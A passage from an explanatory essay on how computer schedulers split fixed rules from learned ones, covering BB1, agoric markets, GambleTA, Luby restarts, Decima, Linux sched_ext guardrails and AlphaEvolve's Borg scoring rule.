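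A simple precaution is to score the old version again whenever the judge changes. The scheduler that stopped counting long jobs seemed to improve from 3.4 to 2.5, but its earlier forecasts also score 2.5 by the new measure, so the apparent improvement came from the change of measure. Which measure is better can't be determined from these scores, but the operator could find out by checking how long people actually wait for their jobs.

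## How schedulers divide the fixed from the learned

A scheduler that tunes itself uses some of the processor time it is supposed to hand out. If the tuning takes 1 millisecond in every 10, jobs take 11 per cent longer until better decisions make up the lost time. The regress is therefore a practical problem for scheduler designers, who have drawn the line between fixed and learned parts in several places.

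### Control decisions on the same agenda

Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program from the 1970s, consisted of many small specialist programs called *knowledge sources*. One might propose words from syllables, and another might check grammar. They all read and wrote hypotheses in a shared store, the *blackboard*. Several were usually ready to act at the same time, so a scheduler calculated a priority for each waiting action and ran the one with the highest. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues present the design in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* as a general framework for coordinating independent processes. But people wrote the scheduling method and fitted it to speech, so another application would have needed its own version.

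Barbara Hayes-Roth's BB1 (1985) made the priorities changeable. It has a second blackboard for a control plan, which determines how the scheduler rates actions. Some knowledge sources work on the task and others revise the plan, and both kinds wait on the same list. Johnson and Hayes-Roth (1987), in *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture*, describe a cycle of three steps:

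1. Carry out the chosen action. If it changes the control plan, it may change how BB1 rates actions from then on.
2. Add any newly triggered actions to the list, and rate everything on the list by the current plan.
3. Choose the action with the highest rating.

Deciding how to decide is then another action on the list, and so is deciding how to make that decision. The cycle stays fixed because something has to run the actions, and it can be very simple because the plan contains the knowledge about what matters.

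Johnson and Hayes-Roth trace this in PROTEAN, a BB1 program that works out how the parts of a protein fit together in space. At cycle 27, the highest-rated action was to fit helices 2 and 3 to each other, but PROTEAN couldn't do that until it had placed helix 3.

| Cycle | Action | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Place helix 2 | Task |
| 28 | Set a goal: narrow down the many possible positions of helix 2 | Control |
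| 29 | Set a goal: get helix 3 placed | Control |
| 30 | Place helix 3 | Task |
| 31 | Remove the goal for helix 3 | Control |
| 32 | Narrow down the positions of helix 2 | Task |
| 33 | Remove the goal for helix 2 | Control |
| 34 | Fit helices 2 and 3 to each other | Task |

Half of these cycles went on control, as did eight of the first ten in the run. A control cycle may take much less time than a task cycle, and Johnson and Hayes-Roth report that the benefits of control reasoning seemed to outweigh its overhead. But nothing in the three steps limits how much of it the system does. PROTEAN's plan always favoured control actions, and they note that a chain of subgoals could continue indefinitely. BB1 thus removes the need for separate levels, but whoever writes the knowledge sources must decide how much control reasoning it does.

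### Programs that bid for time

In 1988, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed letting programs buy processor time from each other. They called such systems *agoric*, after the Greek word for a marketplace. *Markets and Computation* sketches a design in which the owners of a machine charge programs for using it. The programs pass the cost on to the programs they serve, and the user pays in the end. A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering*, suggests auctioning each slice of processor time to the highest bidder.

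In *Markets and Computation*, the fixed part is a set of property rules: no program can read or tamper with another's contents, programs can pass on access rights only by mutual consent, and each program pays for what it uses. The paper deliberately leaves processor scheduling out of the fixed part. It argues that any fixed general rule for sharing processor time would be grossly inefficient on a large and varied system, because knowledge about which tasks matter is spread among thousands of programmers.

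A market also puts a price on learning. Suppose a program that tunes the scheduler's forecasts estimates that its next search will save users 30 units of money, and the search needs 20 slices of time. The program can pay up to 1.5 per slice, so it runs at night, when a slice costs 1, and waits during the day, when a slice costs 2. The market price supplies the cost of computing in Russell and Wefald's formula, but the savings still have to be estimated. A program that keeps overestimating its own usefulness will run out of money, which is Gwern's bankruptcy test on a small scale.

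Bidding takes time too. If preparing a bid takes 1 millisecond, that is reasonable for a slice of 100 milliseconds but far too long for a slice of 2. *Markets and Computation* therefore predicts that small programs will group into "firms" that use central planning internally and trade only with the outside. A program also can't raise its bid while it is waiting to run, so Drexler and Miller let bids rise automatically at a preset rate, which is a small piece of fixed scheduling inside the market.

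Will Pearson took up the idea in a short post to a discussion group. Pearson (2010), in *The Computer Admin problem*, starts from the observation that the average person doesn't make a good computer administrator. He wants the machine to find and maintain pairings between programs and resources that keep the user satisfied. He rules out a large random search through possible programs, because the computer would probably become unusable while the search ran. His proposal has three parts:

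- *Capability-based security*, in which a program can use a resource only if it holds an unforgeable token for it, protects ownership.
- A market decides who owns what, with the user as the source of money.
- Programmers supply the first agents, which already have a decent idea of what they are doing.

Pearson fixes the rules of ownership because ordinary systems protect ownership badly. In his example, when one program shares memory for another to read, the other may also be able to write to it. Programs would learn nothing useful from a market in which they could take resources without paying. Because the money comes from the user, the user is the judge, and the programs can't change that, though they might learn to please the user in ways that do no real good. With the third part, Pearson accepts some of the case for building in knowledge, since a market of ignorant bidders could take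 a long time to become useful.

Pearson's post is a statement of intent, and there is little evidence on how such markets perform. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* found that few of the many proposals for economic allocation in computers had become operational. It still concluded that markets are useful, as long as designers develop the trading rules and the rest of the system together.

### Solvers that share a processor

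Some scheduling problems give a learner much clearer feedback. Suppose several programs can solve the same problem, and nobody knows in advance which will be fastest. Running them all in parallel is safe but wastes computation. Trying each one on many practice problems first can take longer than the real work.

Gagliolo and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Learning dynamic algorithm portfolios*, describe a scheduler for this case, GambleTA, that learns while it works. It has four layers:

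1. The solvers run side by side, each with a share of the processor. When one finds a solution, they all stop.
2. A statistical model estimates how long each solver takes on problems of a given size, and GambleTA updates it after every problem. A run that GambleTA stopped early counts as evidence that the solver needs at least that long.
3. Eleven *time allocators* use the model to propose shares. One always proposes equal shares. Nine minimise the time needed to reach a given chance of success, from 10 to 90 per cent. The last maximises the chance of a solution before the next review of the shares.
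4. A bandit method called Exp4 mixes the proposals. After each problem it gives more weight to the allocators that had assigned more time to the winning solver.

Reviewing the shares during a run can reduce the average solving time. Suppose solver A takes 1 minute on half of all problems and never finishes on the rest, while solver B always takes 10 minutes. Dividing the time equally between them averages 11 minutes, which is slower than running B alone. The best fixed division gives A 24 per cent of the time and averages 8.7 minutes. Running A for 1 minute, then switching to B if the problem is still unsolved, averages 6 minutes.

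GambleTA learned this tactic in its first test. The task was to decide whether each of 1,899 logical formulas could be made true, and about half could. One solver was fast when a solution existed but ran forever when none did, while the other could handle both cases. Most of the allocators soon learned to start with the first solver and switch to the second if the first found no solution.

In the second test, two solvers had to find the most valuable set of compatible bids in an auction. The table compares GambleTA with an imaginary scheduler that always knows which solver will be faster. Giving both solvers equal shares of the time would take exactly 100 per cent longer than this scheduler.

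| | Logical formulas | Auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | 1,899 | 10,664 |
| Extra time, first half of the problems | 15.3% | 5.0% |
| Extra time, second half | 12.4% | 2.6% |
| Problems on which equal shares would have been faster, second half | 5.8% | 14.8% |

An earlier method for the auctions took 8 per cent longer than the ideal. It used 28 features of each problem and a long training phase, whereas GambleTA used two features and no separate training. The two methods were tested on different sets of problems, but GambleTA was clearly competitive.

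On formulas that could be made true, GambleTA did worse than the averages suggest. It took 186 per cent longer than the ideal in the second half of the sequence, up from 166 per cent in the first. It had learned to give up on the first solver fairly early, which saves a lot of time when a formula has no solution and loses some when it has one. This reduces the total time, but it might not suit a user who cares about particular problems.

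Gagliolo and Schmidhuber also left the scheduler's own computing time out of these figures. In one run on the formulas, solving took about 24 minutes, and the model and allocators took about 4.5 minutes more. Including those minutes would raise the extra time from about 14 per cent to roughly 35. Their code was in slow, unoptimised Matlab, so a better version would add much less time.

### What the bandit's guarantee is worth

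Exp4 is at the top because it has a regret bound. With *M* problems, *K* solvers and *N* allocators, its expected regret is at most

2.63 × √(*M* × *K* × ln *N*)

Regret is measured against the best single allocator, and each problem gives a reward between 0 and 1. For the 1,899 formulas, the bound on total regret is about 251, or 0.13 per problem. The reward is logarithmic and covers run times that differ by up to a factor of a million, so if the whole shortfall came from longer run times, the bound would allow a typical problem to take about six times as long as under the best allocator. GambleTA did far better than that, so the bound is mainly useful as protection against very poor performance.

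More usefully, the bound grows slowly with *N*. Doubling the number of allocators from 11 to 22 raises it by only about 14 per cent, so a designer who can't decide between two allocators can include both. Gagliolo and Schmidhuber say they took no care in choosing the set, and the tests support this approach. When working on formulas, Exp4 discarded the allocator that looks ahead to the next review, but it gave that allocator substantial weight on auctions. The whole set did at least as well as any single allocator paired only with equal shares.

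In Gagliolo and Schmidhuber's earlier *Dynamic Algorithm Portfolios*, the scheduler began with equal shares and moved towards giving half the time to the solver it expected to be fastest, a quarter to the next, and so on, following a timetable that ignored how good the model was. Even so, when choosing among 76 solvers, it needed less than a thousandth of the training time of a conventional method and was faster overall on three test problems. Exp4, the bandit that replaced this timetable, sets its weights according to results. It changes them only once per problem, while the allocators can revise their shares several times within one, so the upper level moves more slowly, as the theory of two-timescale learning recommends.

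Much of the system is still fixed. People choose the solvers, the features, the form of the reward, when the scheduler reviews the shares, and Exp4 itself. If none of the allocators learns anything, Exp4 will favour equal shares, which with 50 solvers could take 50 times as long as the ideal.

A later doctoral thesis, *Online Dynamic Algorithm Portfolios* (2010), tested the design mostly on data from solver competitions and reported robust performance in a variety of settings. Tornede, Bengs and Hüllermeier later studied the related task of picking one solver for each new problem in *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback*. They required that the memory and computation for each decision not grow as problems accumulate, whereas GambleTA's model stores every run.

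Tornede and colleagues also found that a guarantee can get in the way. One of their methods tries the solver with the most optimistic plausible run time. When some runs hit a time limit, the proof requires a wider margin of uncertainty:

new margin = old margin × (1 + 2 × log of the time limit × √(number of runs that hit it))

With a limit of 1,000 seconds and 100 such runs, the margin is about 139 times wider and is usually much larger than the estimated run time. Methods based on Thompson sampling, the kind of exploration suggested earlier for AIXI, did particularly well in the tests.

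### A proved strategy beside a learned one

Some solvers make random choices, and a bad early choice can keep them running for hours. Suppose half of all runs finish in 1 second and the rest take an hour. Letting every run finish takes about 30 minutes on average. Stopping each run after 1 second and starting again takes an average of two runs, or 2 seconds. But a scheduler that stops each run slightly too soon will never solve anything, so choosing the cutoff requires some information about the run times.

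In 1993, Michael Luby and others found a strategy that needs no such knowledge. It restarts the solver after 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, … units of time, so it keeps trying short runs and occasionally tries a much longer one. If the best possible strategy takes *t* steps on average, this one very probably takes no more than

192 × *t* × (log₂ *t* + 5)

When *t* is 1,000, the limit is about 2,900 times as long as the best strategy takes, so again the proof guarantees much less than the strategy usually achieves.

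In *Learning Restart Strategies*, Gagliolo and Schmidhuber run this fixed strategy alongside a learned one, which uses the run times so far to estimate the best time to restart. At each restart, a bandit method chooses between the two. It shifts towards whichever has been solving problems faster, but always keeps a minimum share of the restarts for the fixed strategy, roughly a tenth in a sequence of 100 problems.

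They tested the method on nine sets of 100 graph-colouring problems. On the easiest set, where restarting was unnecessary, the fixed strategy alone took five times as long as the combination. On sets where a few unlucky runs took extremely long, the combination avoided those runs and did almost as well as the best single restart point chosen in hindsight. It did less well when problems in a set needed very different restart points, because it learned only one for the whole set.

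The protection is easiest to work out if the shares are shares of time. If the fixed strategy alone would need 60 minutes and gets half the processor, it finishes within 120 minutes, whatever the learned strategy does. The combination therefore takes at most twice as long as the fixed strategy alone, ignoring the time needed to switch between them. The same argument applies to the learned strategy:

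| Time for the fixed strategy | Longest time compared with the fixed strategy alone | Longest time compared with the learned strategy alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1/10 | 10 times | 1.11 times |
| 1/100 | 100 times | 1.01 times |

The fixed part's share depends on how much the designer trusts the learner. Half is a good starting point, because the worst case is then mild on both sides. The designer can reduce the share once the system has a long record of success, though not to zero if they want any guarantee.

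This works because both strategies are trying to solve the same problem and only one has to succeed. An ordinary scheduler has to finish every job, but in 2018 Manish Purohit, Zoya Svitkina and Ravi Kumar showed that a similar mixture works there too. Half of the processor goes to the job with the shortest forecast, and all unfinished jobs share the other half equally. For the opening example, with jobs of 24, 3 and 3 units, the average finishing times are:

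| Method | Forecasts in the right order | Long job wrongly forecast as shortest |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecasts | 13 | 27 |
| Share equally throughout | 16 | 16 |
| Half and half | 14 | 22 |

Every job gets at least half the processor time it would get from equal sharing, so it takes at most twice as long to finish. Here the mixture keeps most of the benefit of good forecasts and avoids nearly half the harm from bad ones.

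### Training in advance

If a learner's experiments would disrupt real work, a designer can train it beforehand and then stop the learning. Decima, an influential early example that Hongzi Mao and others published in 2019, schedules data-processing jobs on a cluster of machines. Each job consists of stages that depend on one another, and a neural network chooses which stage to run next and how many machines the job may use.

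The network learned by reinforcement in a simulator. At first its decisions were so poor that jobs piled up without limit, so the researchers began with short simulations and gradually lengthened them. They also compared decisions on identical sequences of arriving jobs, because otherwise the network would have got credit when few jobs happened to arrive. On a real cluster of 25 machines, Decima reduced the average time to finish a job by at least 21 per cent compared with hand-tuned rules.

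What froze with the network was a set of expectations about the load. In one simulated test, jobs arrived every 45 seconds on average:

| Scheduler | Average time to finish a job, in seconds |
|---|---|
| Best handmade rule | 91.2 |
| Decima, trained on the same load | 65.4 |
| Decima, trained on a mixture of loads | 82.3 |
| Decima, trained on jobs arriving every 75 seconds | 104.8 |

Training the scheduler on the wrong load turned a 28 per cent gain into a 15 per cent loss, while training it on a mixture of loads kept about a third of the gain. A designer who freezes a learned scheduler is therefore predicting what future jobs will be like, much as a designer who writes a rule by hand does. The broader the training data, the further off that prediction can safely be.

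### Guardrails in the kernel

The kernel, the core of an operating system, is a harder place for a learned policy. It has to make some decisions within microseconds, and a bad one can freeze the whole machine. Since 2024, Linux has had a mechanism called sched_ext that lets people replace its scheduling policy while the machine is running. Three parts of the mechanism stay fixed:

- A verifier checks each new policy before it loads, and rejects code that might run forever or use memory it shouldn't.
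- A watchdog removes the policy if a job that is ready to run has waited too long, by default 30 seconds.
- The standard scheduler remains available, and Linux returns to it whenever the new policy fails.

These parts make it reasonable to try a policy that nobody fully understands, but they don't ensure that the policy is any good. A policy that makes every job take twice as long, but never leaves one waiting for 30 seconds, passes the verifier and doesn't trigger the watchdog.

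Divyanshu Saxena and others addressed this gap in a 2025 proposal for operating-system guardrails. Kernel developers would state a property the system should keep and an action to take if it doesn't, and software would turn these statements into monitors inside the kernel. In one example, a neural network predicts whether a storage device is about to respond slowly. If more than 5 per cent of requests turn out slow after the network has let them through, the guardrail switches the network off. The proposal describes the design and its open problems but doesn't measure how much such guardrails would help.

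How much guardrails can help depends on how soon they act. Suppose a learned policy normally saves 10 per cent of running time but doubles it when conditions change, so that a minute of failure undoes ten minutes of benefit. If the guardrail acts within 30 seconds, the policy is worth having as long as failures are more than about 5 minutes apart. If it takes 10 minutes to act, failures have to be at least 100 minutes apart. Improving the monitor might therefore help more than improving the policy.

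### Schedulers written by language models

A language model can write a policy as ordinary code that runs without the model. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had found a new rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A language model repeatedly proposed changes to a scoring function, and a simulator tested each version on records from the data centres.

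The result is short enough to work through by hand. For each machine, let *c* be the processor capacity the job needs divided by what is free, and let *m* be the same ratio for memory. Then

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory:

| Machine | Free processors | Free memory | *c* | *m* | Score |
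|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |
| B | 4 | 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.9 |

The rule chooses A. Putting the job on B would leave 2 processors and 56 gigabytes of memory free, and much of that memory might go to waste because few jobs need so much memory and so little processing. The last two terms of the formula penalise this kind of mismatch.

Google had used the rule for more than a year by the time of the report, recovering an average of 0.7 per cent of its computing resources worldwide. Google preferred it to a scheduler based on deep reinforcement learning, partly because engineers could read it, debug it and predict its behaviour. Once the search is over, the scheduler is as predictable as one that a person wrote, which answers much of the usual objection to learned rules.

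SchedCP, which Yusheng Zheng and others described in 2025, applies the idea to individual Linux machines. Language-model agents study what a machine is doing, choose or write a policy for it, and load the policy through sched_ext after further checks. The best result was a speed-up of 1.79 times. SchedCP also cost 13 times less than asking an agent to write a scheduler, largely because it keeps a library of existing policies to build on. The language model works slowly and makes occasional improvements, while the code it produces makes the fast scheduling decisions.

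### Fitting the arrangement to the decisions

The time a scheduler has for each decision rules out some of these designs. GambleTA's learning took about 0.14 seconds per problem, which is negligible for problems that last minutes but too long for a kernel that switches between jobs many times a second. Decima needed a few milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough for a cluster. The Borg rule needs only a few arithmetic operations. When a scheduler has to decide faster, more of the learning has to happen outside the decision itself.

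The division also depends on the feedback. A solver either finds an answer or doesn't, so GambleTA can learn safely during real work, and its fixed selector has a regret bound that limits the harm from a bad model. Decima's results depend on which jobs happen to arrive as well as on its decisions. It needed thousands of simulated runs to separate the two effects, and no operator would want to do those runs on a live cluster.

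A fallback suits both kinds of system, but how it runs depends on whether the work can be shared. If it can, as with restarts, the simple strategy can run all the time with a known overhead. If only one policy can control the machine, the fallback takes over only after a monitor detects a problem, and there is no guarantee about anything the monitor doesn't measure.

A designer can combine all of this by freezing a learned rule, keeping the standard scheduler ready, and repeating the search from time to time. That adds one more setting, the interval between searches. Suppose a search uses 2 per cent of a month's output, and the frozen rule loses another 1 per cent of output for each month that passes, because the jobs slowly change. With *n* months between searches, the average loss per month is

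2/*n* + *n*/2 per cent

The loss is 2 per cent if the designer repeats the search every two months, and 2.5 per cent if the designer repeats it every month or every four months. The operator could add another level to learn the interval, but here it would reduce the loss by at most half a percentage point compared with a guess that is wrong by a factor of two.
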